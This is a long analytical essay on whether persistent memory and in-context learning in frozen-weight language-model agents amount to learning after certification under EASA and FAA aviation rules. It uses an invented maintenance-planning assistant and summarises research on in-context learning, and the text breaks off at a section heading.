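# In-context learning and persistent agent memory as learning after certification

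## How a system with a frozen model can still change

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to certify aviation systems that contain machine learning through a method called learning assurance. It consists of planned actions that show the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The method applies to offline learning, where all training ends before approval. EASA's texts leave out online learning, where the system keeps learning in service.

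A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, looks like a case of offline learning because the developer stops training it before release and the numbers that training produced stay fixed from then on. Developers also build these models into agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, often with notes that last from one task to the next and sometimes with tools that the agent wrote itself. An agent can behave differently in December than it did in June with exactly the same model inside. Whether this is learning after certification depends on what a certificate covers and what counts as learning.

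### What a certificate covers

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the European Union law that established EASA, defines certification as recognition, based on "an appropriate assessment", that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements. The authority issues a certificate to attest this, then keeps checking that the holder complies, which the law calls oversight.

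Under the American rules, published online in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a type design, which consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration, with data on materials, dimensions and manufacturing processes. The applicant submits the design with test reports and computations. For most aircraft the evidence includes at least 150 hours of flight, or 300 if the turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft. Once the applicant has shown that an aircraft matches its drawings, nobody may alter it before the FAA tests it unless the FAA agrees, so that the test results apply to the design submitted.

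The rules allow later changes to the type design and classify them by their effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability. All other changes are major, and a change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation needs a new certificate.

Aviation law treats an aircraft's design separately from the individual aircraft. The handbook *Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate, which approves the design, does not authorise operation, and that each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. This distinction is also useful for agents, because copies that are identical when they leave the developer can become different through use.

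### Evaluation before release

No regulator certifies general-purpose language models in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth already makes it hard to specify a configuration and a list of requirements like those for a fuel pump.

Governments do ask for evidence. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) reports that US federal policy relies largely on voluntary safeguards and that bills to require evaluation before deployment have not become law. Under SB 53, California's statute on the most capable models, developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have powers to verify the claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Article 55 of the European AI Act goes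 further by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, though *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* (Libnanews) notes that this does not give every application a safety certificate. A scheme closer to certification exists so far only as a non-binding recommendation. In November 2026, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) reported that a California state agency wants licensed outside bodies to test such models continuously and send regulators their unredacted findings.

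Evaluation before release is thus the closest thing these models have to certification. Like the result of a flight test, the result of an evaluation holds for the configuration tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that safety scores measured by querying a model directly do not transfer to deployments in which other software surrounds the same model.

### The parts of an agent

One invented example illustrates all the terms. An airline uses a language-model agent to plan maintenance. Planners type in questions, and the agent proposes which job to do on which aircraft, when, and in which hangar.

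The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training that define the model. The assistant's general knowledge that hydraulic pumps wear out is stored in its weights. A *frozen model* is one whose weights don't change after approval or release.

The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces an output. When a planner asks about tonight's work, the context contains the airline's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the question.

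*In-context learning* is a change in how the model performs a task, caused by examples or information in the context, with no change of weights. Given three work orders in the airline's own shorthand, the assistant writes the fourth in the same shorthand. (Whether this is learning in a mathematical sense is a separate dispute.)

*Retrieval* means fetching documents from an outside store and placing them in the context. For example, the assistant finds the manual's page on a pump and adds it to the context before answering.

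*Persistent memory* consists of records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. For example, the assistant notes on Tuesday that one hangar has no jack for wide-body aircraft, and on Thursday it uses that note to send a wide-body elsewhere. People can read and edit these records. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that memory held in weights or other internal states is harder to inspect and correct.

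The *scaffold* is everything else that turns the model into an agent: prompts, tools and program code. In the assistant, it is the program that runs the manual search, gives the model the results and passes the finished plan to the scheduling database. In some designs the agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools or code, which makes the scaffold self-modifying. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes one such design. After a failed task, a language model picks the stored skill most responsible for the failure, and the system rewrites that skill's files, including program code. The system keeps the new version only if it passes an automatic test.

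Weights, scaffold, retrieval store and memory together make up the *configuration*, meaning everything that determines behaviour at a given moment.

### Notation

Write θ for the weights, x for the input, m for the memory and s for the scaffold. Here m takes in everything outside the model that the scaffold can look up, so the airline's manuals belong to it as well as the assistant's own notes. At step t, three things happen:

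cₜ = s(xₜ, mₜ)

yₜ ~ π_θ(y | xₜ, cₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The scaffold assembles the context c from the input x and whatever it fetches from memory. The model, π_θ, assigns a probability to every possible output given x and c, and the system draws one output y from this distribution. An update rule U then writes the new memory from the old memory, x and y. A user's correction arrives as the next x, so it needs no separate symbol.

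Researchers who study agent memory write nearly the same thing. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) distinguishes the whole store from the part the agent retrieves at one step. This distinction matters because a record that the scaffold never retrieves has no effect. In the formula of *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), too, memory affects the output through retrieval and does not change θ.

Substituting the first line into the second gives the system's behaviour as a user meets it:

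pₜ(y | x) = π_θ(y | x, s(x, mₜ))

The left side carries a time index although θ and s do not. If a user asks the same question twice, a week apart, the probabilities of the answers can differ because m has changed. Outputs also vary by chance, so showing such a change requires comparing distributions rather than single answers. If m counts as part of the input, however, nothing has changed, because the same x with the same m still gives the same distribution. *Memento-Skills* does this in its mathematics by including the memory in the agent's state, so the rules for how the whole system moves from state to state stay fixed while the skill library grows.

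Changing a system's context does not produce every behavior that retraining can. *SIA* (2026) tested changes to both the scaffold and the weights, and reports that weight updates produced patterns of GPU code that the original model never wrote, however good the scaffold.

### How long a change lasts, and who writes it

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts these changes by which component changes (model, context, tools or architecture) and when. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes similar divisions for agents that write software. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) classifies memory partly by the span of time it covers. For questions about approval, the useful facts are how long a change's effect lasts and who wrote the change.

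| The effect lasts for | The change sits in | Usual writer | In the maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | The context of a single output | The user | A planner pastes tonight's parts list into a question |
| One session | The conversation history | The user and the agent | A planner asks for local times, and the assistant keeps to them until the conversation ends |
| All later sessions | Persistent memory, or a scaffold the agent can rewrite | The agent, often after a user's remark | The note about the missing jack |
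| All users of a shared store | A store that many agents read | The operator, or any agent with access | The airline uploads a revised manual, or one planner's correction reaches every station |

The developer can intervene at any of these levels and can also ship new weights, which is ordinary retraining. The operator here is the airline.

How long a change lasts does not reliably show who made it. The airline's engineers may upload a revised manual to the shared store after weeks of checking. The assistant may also add a note to that store within a second of a conversation ending. The note can affect as many later conversations as the manual, and possibly no person will ever read it.

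### From Monday to Friday

On Monday a planner asks the assistant to schedule work on an aircraft with a broken passenger reading light. The spare part will not arrive until Thursday, and the assistant proposes to ground the aircraft until then. The planner objects that the light can wait for the next scheduled check. The assistant revises the plan and, at the end of the session, stores a rule to defer a job to the next scheduled check when the part is out of stock. The rule omits that the part was a reading light, which is why the correction was right.

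On Friday a different planner asks about another aircraft, which has a failed smoke detector in the cargo hold. This part is out of stock too. The airline's procedures let the aircraft fly for three days with the detector broken, and the next scheduled check is twelve days away. The scaffold searches the memory, finds Monday's rule and puts it in the context, and the assistant defers the job for twelve days.

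Before release, the developer had run this same case with an empty memory, and the assistant looked up the three-day limit and ordered the part by courier. θ, s and x are the same in the test and on Friday, but m differs by one line, which changes c and therefore y. A technician who compared the weights file with the released version would find them identical. Deleting the line would restore the tested behaviour. With persistent memory switched off, the assistant would have lost Monday's correction when that session ended, and would presumably have kept grounding aircraft because of faulty reading lights.

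The error is invented, but Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, built and measured an agent that works much this way. It attempted 97 simulated bank-customer tasks in each of four rounds and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it wrote a rule of the form "when this, then that" into a memory that started empty and was the only thing carried over between rounds. In one condition, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large and these corrections, it solved 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while the same model's results without memory stayed flat.

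In a second experiment, Mistral Large was given a finished store that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, had built. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% because of this change in m, while θ stayed the same.

Tablan and colleagues also acknowledge the Friday problem, that a rule general enough to be useful to another model is general enough to "misfire on a look-alike situation". Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large could solve without memory, it solved 10 with the stored corrections, a loss they consider within chance. The results warrant some caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system and ran each condition only once. The feedback in their tests was also always correct, and an airline could not guarantee that of feedback from its planners.

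There are two ways to describe what happened to the maintenance assistant. On the *parameter reading*, a system learns after approval only if its weights change, so the assistant learned nothing between Monday and Friday. The same frozen model received a different context. On the *behaviour reading*, a system learns after approval if experience in service lastingly changes its behaviour. The assistant did learn in this sense, because one planner's correction changed what it proposed to another planner four days later and would keep affecting its proposals until somebody removed the rule.

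## What aviation certification texts exclude as online learning

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which contains the closest thing aviation has to a definition of learning after certification. EASA uses the paper to tell manufacturers, airlines and other applicants what it expects to ask of them, and may refer to it in certification projects. But the paper is not law, and EASA warns that its objectives are not yet definitive guidance.

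EASA restricts the guidance to "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and excludes online learning. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and Level 3 AI, in which the system has full authority to decide and act.

This guidance would probably cover the airline's maintenance assistant because EASA includes maintenance systems that help schedule tasks meant to detect or prevent unsafe conditions in time. If planners make and carry out every decision themselves, the assistant is at Level 1, assistance to humans. If it enters finished plans in the database on its own but planners can override it, it is at Level 2, human-AI teaming, which Issue 02 also covers.

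The language model inside the assistant fits the scope of EASA's Issue 02 less well. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, including deep learning, and EASA classes generative AI built on large language models as hybrid AI, which it leaves to later issues. A language model is a deep-learning model, but most developers train theirs partly by reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 also leaves out. EASA could therefore exclude the assistant without considering its memory. The memory question still needs an answer because EASA has since proposed to cover reinforcement learning and, by one account, language models.

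### A definition about parameters

In an annex to Issue 02, EASA defines a machine-learning model as a "parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", whose parameters come from training. In offline learning, the model is frozen at the end of development. In online learning, which happens during operations, "the ML model parameters are updated continuously based on data acquired during operation".

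Monday's correction about the reading light was data acquired during operation, but storing it changed no parameter, so it was not online learning as EASA defines it. The assistant also meets the definition of offline learning, because the developer froze its model before release. In the notation above, the definition of online learning depends on θ and leaves out m and s. That definition is the best textual support for the parameter reading, and it is strong support because a definition normally governs the term it defines.

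EASA has changed the wording of the exclusion once. In Issue 01, from 2021, it excluded "adaptive or online learning processes", and in Issue 02 it dropped the word "adaptive". The annex to Issue 02 suggests that the word was redundant, because it lists "adaptive learning" and "continual learning" as other names for online learning. The change therefore does not seem to permit systems that adapt without learning online.

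EASA also uses "adaptivity" in a new way, for one of the capabilities that a Level 2 system needs to work in a team with a person. It defines adaptivity as the capability to change an "active feedback process" to maintain performance despite failures, threats or a changing environment. In a note, EASA warns readers not to confuse this with "the ability to learn during the operations".

Adaptivity is hard to separate from learning during operations when an agent has a memory. When the assistant works around the hangar's missing jack, it maintains its performance in a changed environment, which sounds like the adaptivity that EASA wants. It has also learned something during operations, in the ordinary sense of the word. The annex defines machine learning and several kinds of it, but not learning alone, so it does not settle whether the workaround counts as learning.

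The drafters may never have needed to distinguish the parameter reading from the behaviour reading. The use cases in Issue 02 include a visual landing aid, a system that suggests radio frequencies, predictions of climb and descent rates, and the detection of damage in X-ray images. A typical image-recognition model can store experience only in its parameters, so both readings give the same answer and a definition that mentions parameters is sufficient. The definition is therefore good evidence of which systems EASA had in mind, but much weaker evidence of how EASA would rule on a system that keeps notes.

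### No capability of online learning

The technical part of Issue 02 repeats the exclusion in broader wording. Under objective LM-02, which covers training requirements, EASA expects the applicant to confirm that "the AI-based system presents no capability of online learning". EASA adds that it will not accept applications with online learning at this stage.

The list of limits applies to the model, whereas this sentence applies to the whole AI-based system, including its scaffold and memory. It also covers what the system can do, even if it never does it. On the parameter reading, an agent passes as long as no part of it can alter the weights. An agent with access to a tool for retraining its own model would fail even if it had never used the tool. On the behaviour reading, the maintenance assistant would also fail unless the airline stopped it from writing to its memory.

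An airline or its supplier would most likely buy a language model ready-made, and EASA has a separate list of objectives for such off-the-shelf models. LM-02, which includes the request to confirm that the system cannot learn online, does not apply to them, presumably because a buyer has no say in how the seller trains the model. That request extends the exclusion to the whole system, so its absence leaves a gap where a language-model agent is most likely to come up. The general exclusion still applies, but its narrower wording refers to the model.

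EASA asks buyers of off-the-shelf models to analyse the model's functions, check them against the requirements and deactivate the ones they don't use. In-context learning is arguably one of these functions. It can't be switched off in the weights, so a buyer who wanted to deactivate it would have to control what enters the context, including what comes from memory.

### The W-shaped process and the freeze

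Conventional aviation development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from requirements to parts and then back up, verifying each level. EASA extends the V into a W by adding steps for data and training, and calls the result the learning assurance process.

The developer starts with requirements. It refines the whole system's operating conditions into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part. For a camera, the ODD might include ranges of brightness, contrast and blur. The developer also sets requirements for the data, such as accuracy, origin and coverage of the ODD.

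In the next step, data management, the developer collects and prepares the data, labels them where the method needs labels, and divides them into a training set that shapes the model, a validation set for tuning it and a test set for measuring the result. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. To check coverage, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the examples in each resulting cell. Ten parameters with five intervals each give almost ten million cells. The parameters of a planner's typed question are also hard to define. EASA accepts that some parameters will have to be defined by meaning, and gives computer vision as an example.

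The developer then trains the model and checks it on the validation set, repeating both steps until the model performs as expected. Next, the developer uses the test set to verify the trained model's performance, its stability under small disturbances of the input, and its robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA warns that if the developer changes the data or the training in response to the results, the test set may no longer be valid and may need to be replaced.

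The developer freezes the model at this point, as one of the first steps in implementation. According to EASA, this means turning the weight variables into constants and removing the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. The developer then converts the model to run on its target hardware, producing what is called the inference model. The developer reruns the test set on the inference model and explains any differences from the earlier results. Integration tests follow, first on the target hardware and then inside the subsystem with representative connections to sensors and other parts. Finally, the developer confirms that all the verification is complete and that the test data cover the whole ODD.

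The process places the freeze between verifying the trained model and verifying the inference model, the list of limits places it at approval, and the annex places it at the end of development. For a landing aid the difference hardly matters, since the weights don't change between these points. But an agent could gather memories during integration tests. The developer would then have to decide whether to erase them before release or submit them as part of the tested configuration, and none of the three descriptions covers this choice.

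Some of the evidence depends only on the weights. The records of where the training data came from and how training went stay true whatever the agent later writes in its memory. Results about outputs are more fragile, and the mathematics that EASA cites shows why. It asks for a bound on the generalisation gap, which in simplified notation is

G(f) = |E_out(f) − E_in(f)|

Here f is the model, E_in its error on the training data and E_out the error to expect in operation. A bound has the form

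P(G(f) < ε) > 1 − δ

which means that the gap stays below a tolerance ε except with a small probability δ, taken over the training sets that the developer might have drawn. One classical result that EASA quotes gives

G(f) < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a family of functions the model belongs to. With d = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is below about 0.087. A model that errs on 2% of its training data would then err on less than 11% of cases in operation. EASA concedes that for neural networks such bounds are often too loose to be of use without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime it allows bounds that come from a large test set and do not depend on the model's complexity.

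Either way, the bound applies to one function f. For an agent with a memory, f is the function the agent computes with the memory's contents as they were on release day.

An applicant could count the memory as part of the input, which keeps the function fixed but moves the difficulty to the data. EASA defines generalisation on the assumption that unseen data in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. Notes that planners and the agent write over months of work need not resemble the memories the developer tested. The agent's proposals also influence which corrections it receives and stores next. Freezing the weights therefore preserves this part of the evidence only if the memory also stays within the range the developer tested.

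### Where a memory store would sit

EASA divides an AI-based system into subsystems. At least one of them contains an AI/ML constituent, a bounded collection of hardware and software that supports one function. Inside the constituent, at least one AI/ML item holds the model, and traditional items prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. Traditional items contain no machine-learning model and remain subject to the existing rules for aviation software and hardware.

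EASA's description of this scheme does not mention memory stores, retrieval indexes or prompt files. An applicant would have to classify them by what they do, and the classification affects how much assurance each one gets.

| Place in the system | What might go there | Assurance that would follow | Consequence for Monday's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI/ML item, with the model | A store that the designer treats as part of the model | Full learning assurance, including the freeze | The assistant could not save it |
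| Inside the constituent, as a traditional item | A prompt file, or the program that assembles the context | Software assurance for the item, plus tests of the whole constituent | Saving it would alter a constituent that the developer had already tested |
| Elsewhere in the system | A database that other software also uses | Existing rules for software and data | The rule would reach the constituent as input, and the ODD would have to allow for it |

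A prompt file is the easy case because its text is fixed, so the developer can give it a version number and test it with everything else. The file prepares the model's input, and EASA already asks for requirements on how the developer will prepare input data in both development and operation.

A retrieval index is less simple because many retrieval systems use a second machine-learning model to match questions with documents. Under EASA's definition, an item that contains a machine-learning model cannot count as traditional, so the matching software would need learning assurance even if the documents did not.

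A memory store is hard to classify as part of the AI/ML item because the assistant's notes, unlike a model's parameters, don't come from training. An applicant would have good commercial reasons to put the store elsewhere in the system and call it a database, especially since aviation already has rules for data that change in service. But EASA treats any input preparation that the AI/ML constituent needs to function as part of that constituent. If the assistant reached its approved performance only with its memory, the applicant could hardly argue that the memory was unnecessary.

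Even a memory store outside the constituent is still partly subject to the process. EASA asks for monitoring of the ODD and detection of inputs that fall outside it, so the developer would have to define which stored rules the model may receive. "Defer the job when the part is out of stock" is ordinary maintenance English, and a monitor that checked only topic and format would accept it. Monday's rule is faulty because it lacks a condition, and a missing condition can't be detected by setting an allowed range, as one would for brightness or blur.

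Configuration management is also a practical problem. EASA wants version and change control for everything in the constituent's life cycle, and lists data sets and the tools that transform them among the controlled items. If a memory store were on that list, every note saved to it would be a change to a controlled item. An assistant at one airline that saved fifty notes a day would make more than 18,000 such changes a year.

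### Wording on the side of behaviour

Some definitions in Issue 02 favour the behaviour reading, but only weakly. They are general, whereas the specific definition of online learning refers to parameters, and readers of technical rules usually let the specific definition prevail. EASA describes machine learning as the development of algorithms that let computers "evolve behaviours based on observing data", and it defines a training data set as data fed to a model "in order to establish its behaviour". Taken literally, the second definition means that Monday's rule counts as training data, since the assistant stored it so that the model would behave differently.

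EASA's requirements for changes to a model provide a better argument. Before approval, a developer may shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which can alter nearly every number in it. EASA allows this optimisation during implementation if the model's behaviour and performance stay the same. Otherwise, the developer has to take the change back to the learning process and verify it there. The requirement therefore depends on how the change affects behaviour, and altering parameters does not trigger it by itself.

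EASA also considers the converse case, in which a model moves to a new place, such as a function approved for one airport that an applicant wants to use at another. Although the model is already approved, EASA considers most of the objectives applicable again, including those for ODD definition, data collection, generalisation bounds and tests of the integrated model. It also warns of model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because real-world conditions no longer match its training data, and recommends methods to detect this in recorded data.

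None of this makes a memory a form of online learning, and the parameter reading is still the better interpretation of that term. But EASA bases approval on how a system behaves in declared conditions, and fixed weights are one way to keep that behaviour stable. EASA could agree with an applicant that the maintenance assistant does not learn online and still refuse to approve it because its memory had changed the tested configuration or carried the inputs outside the ODD. The applicant's evidence for approval would therefore still have to cover the memory.

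### Texts since 2024

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice covers data-driven systems and that EASA gave the public three months to comment. EASA presents the notice as detailed specifications that respond to the European AI Act's requirements.

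EASA's summary of the notice does not mention online learning. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 02, which excludes online learning. The drafters probably kept that exclusion. If they also kept the definition, the word "parameters" would move from a discussion paper towards formal rules, where applicants and regulators would have more reason to argue over it.

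A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was unfinished when EASA published Issue 02. EASA expects industry standards to supply detail on how to define an ODD and on data quality. In the United States, the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. These terms separate systems by whether learning has finished and don't specify where a system stores what it learns. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory is learned AI with respect to its weights. Whether it is also learning AI depends, again, on whether learning is defined as a change in parameters or a change in behaviour.

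Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is dated 3 June 2026, according to a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In its announcement, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and listed the additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations with no person present. Online learning is not on the list, and the addition of reinforcement learning does not cover it, because a developer can complete reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze the model.

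*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's account of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that the document explicitly includes large language models. It says the document also leaves room for off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The blog is not an authority on what a regulator will accept, and it does not mention online learning either. Neither it nor the announcement settles whether Proposed Issue 03 keeps the exclusion. In Issue 02, EASA for now rejects any machine learning in items at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B.

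Symbolic AI may matter more than reinforcement learning for agents with memories. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes symbolic AI as reasoning over an explicit knowledge base, and reports that EASA proposes to assure it by examining whether that knowledge base is correct and complete. An agent's store of "when this, then that" rules looks far more like a knowledge base than like a set of weights. If EASA accepted the comparison, it could demand assurance for an agent's memory without calling the agent's note-taking learning. It would still have to decide whether an agent may add to a knowledge base that engineers checked before approval.

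EASA's conference paper may offer a more direct route for the maintenance assistant. It discusses AI tools that approved organisations, such as maintenance companies, use in their work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on the outputs in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, the first question about Friday's proposal is whether a planner would have compared the twelve-day deferral with the three-day limit before the aircraft flew.

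## What theory says about learning without weight changes

In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a definition of learning that much of the field still uses and that doesn't mention weights. By this definition, a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience.

For the maintenance assistant, the tasks are planners' requests, the experience is planners' corrections, and the measure could be the share of plans that comply with the airline's procedures. If that share rises as corrections accumulate, the assistant learns, even if its model is frozen. The agent that Tablan and colleagues built also meets the definition, because it solved more tasks as it stored rules.

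Mitchell's definition does not quite match the behaviour reading. It requires improvement, so a rule that only caused mistakes like Friday's would not count as learning, although a regulator would worry more about it. It also sets no minimum duration, so a model that picks up a shorthand from three work orders has learned, even if it loses the shorthand when the session ends.

The definition is also very permissive. It covers a telephone directory, which can be used to answer more queries as its publisher adds entries, though few people would say that a directory learns. Theorists have therefore asked more specifically whether a frozen model processes the examples it reads as a training algorithm would.

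### One attention layer as one training step

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers, which combine information across tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

For every token, an attention layer computes a key, a value and a query by multiplying the token's vector by fixed matrices that belong to the weights θ. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens in the context and adds up their values, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys match better. Standard transformers pass the matches through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, left the softmax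 out. What remains is linear attention, whose output for a query q is

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the i-th token in the context.

Now take an ordinary training problem. A linear model predicts Wx for an input x, and a developer wants to fit the matrix W to N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The squared error is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves W a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With learning rate η, one step replaces W with

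W − (η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the step gives W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, and the trained model's prediction for a new input x is

Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This has the same form as linear attention, and the two sums are equal if the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is the new input x, and the values are the outputs yᵢ multiplied by η/N. An attention layer can therefore return the prediction of a model trained for one step on the examples in its context, without any weights changing.

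Suppose the context contains two examples, (1,0)→2 and (0,1)→−1, and the effective step η/N is 1. Gradient descent from W = 0 adds 2 × (1,0) and −1 × (0,1), which gives W = (2,−1). For the input (1,1), this model predicts 2 − 1 = 1. The attention layer compares the query (1,1) with the keys (1,0) and (0,1) and gets a match of 1 in each case. It then adds the values, 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. (A single step fits both examples exactly only because their inputs are perpendicular and have length one. Most data would need more steps.)

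The construction also works if W does not start at zero. Von Oswald and colleagues put the starting matrix W₀ inside the layer's value matrix, so each example's value becomes the error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ. The layer then uses these errors to correct its prediction.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them. The researchers therefore trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input dimensions. The trained layer made the same average error as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, and after a simple rescaling, its weights matched the construction. The layer and gradient descent also performed alike on inputs outside the training range, where both did badly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention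 could not have done better.

Several stacked layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. But one layer of softmax attention, the kind that real language models use, could not match gradient descent by itself. Two attention units side by side can approximately cancel the distortion from the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expect these findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

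### Problems the model never saw in training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, kept the softmax and asked how well a transformer could learn from its context, whatever the mechanism. Their model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and they trained it on no text. For each training prompt, they drew a random 20-entry vector w and listed random inputs x with their outputs w · x. The model had to predict each output from the examples before it.

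They then tested the model on new vectors. When w has 20 unknown numbers, least squares, the best possible method, needs 20 examples to find it exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The model must have computed each new vector from the examples in the prompt, because reusing a vector from training would have left a larger error. It was trained on 32 million vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that using the best of them for each test would still leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a version on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5, and that version did about as well as the first.

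The same training method worked for harder families of functions. When the function was a small neural network, the transformer did as well as a network of the same design trained by gradient descent on the same examples. It also learned unseen decision trees from 100 examples better than two standard tree-learning algorithms did.

At about the same time, Akyürek and colleagues studied linear regression and used a more complicated construction to build weights that make a transformer perform gradient descent. According to *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), Akyürek's group found that only small trained models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like the optimal statistical method. Von Oswald and colleagues disagree, describing the larger models as still using gradient descent, with added transformations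 of the data.

By Mitchell's definition, these frozen transformers learn functions that were not in their training data. This is awkward for an applicant who relies on the parameter reading. But the researchers trained the models specifically to do this, on endless variations of one kind of problem, and nobody trains commercial language models that way.

### Selecting a task the model already knows

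*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains how in-context learning can arise from training a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text. To continue a document sensibly, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can use the same skill on a list of examples. The paper illustrates this with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". The examples indicate only that a nationality should come next, and the model already learned Curie's in training.

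In their formula, z stands for a concept, meaning a pattern that some of the training documents follow:

p(y | prompt) = Σ_z p(y | z, prompt) · p(z | prompt)

The model predicts as if it averaged over all the concepts it has learned, weighting each concept z by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to p(prompt | z) · p(z), which is how well the concept explains the prompt multiplied by how probable the concept was before the prompt.

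A few examples can change these probabilities a lot. Suppose the maintenance assistant's model initially assigns a probability of 99% to the concept that work orders use full sentences and 1% to the concept that they use clipped notes. The context contains three work orders in clipped notes, each ten times as probable under the second concept as under the first. The odds in favour of clipped notes rise from 1:99 to 1000:99, a probability of about 91%, so the model will probably write the fourth work order in clipped notes too.

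Prompts don't look like training documents. After giving a person's nationality, a biography usually goes on to an occupation, and rarely to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence each example gives about the concept outweighs the error introduced by the unnatural jumps between examples.

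The researchers tested the theory on an artificial language. They used five concepts to generate 1,000 training documents, about ten million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning did not appear when they trained on only one concept. It also failed when a model trained on all five concepts received prompts from new ones.

This last result is the most interesting for certification. If in-context learning can only select concepts that training already put into θ, a stored memory can only bring out behaviour that was there at release, and the developer could in principle have tested all of it. The parameter reading would then have a good theoretical basis.

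Monday's rule shows why this gives little reassurance. The assistant could already defer a job to the next scheduled check when it was released, and for reading lights that is the right choice. But the stored rule made it do the same for a smoke detector. A developer who had tested every behaviour separately would still not know which one a given memory would lead to in a given case.

The conflict with Garg and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Their transformer had effectively learned one family of concepts, the linear functions, which has infinitely many members. Choosing the member that fits the examples is Bayesian inference, and for their random vectors and noise-free examples it gives the same answer as least squares. Statisticians call this estimation or learning and don't distinguish it from selection. Whether in-context learning looks like remembering or like learning therefore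 depends partly on how large a family of concepts the model learned in training. Calling it "selection" is natural when there are five concepts but explains very little when there is a continuous range of them.

Later work on the Bayesian account supports this. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes one analysis that bounds the error in context by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of mixture components the model has to choose from and τ is the context length. Squaring N therefore only doubles the context length needed for the same guarantee. The survey also reports work in which transformers, unlike the models of Xie and colleagues, imitated a Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from their training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to large language models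 and extends it to activation steering, in which an engineer changes a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal signals.

### Whether language models use gradient descent

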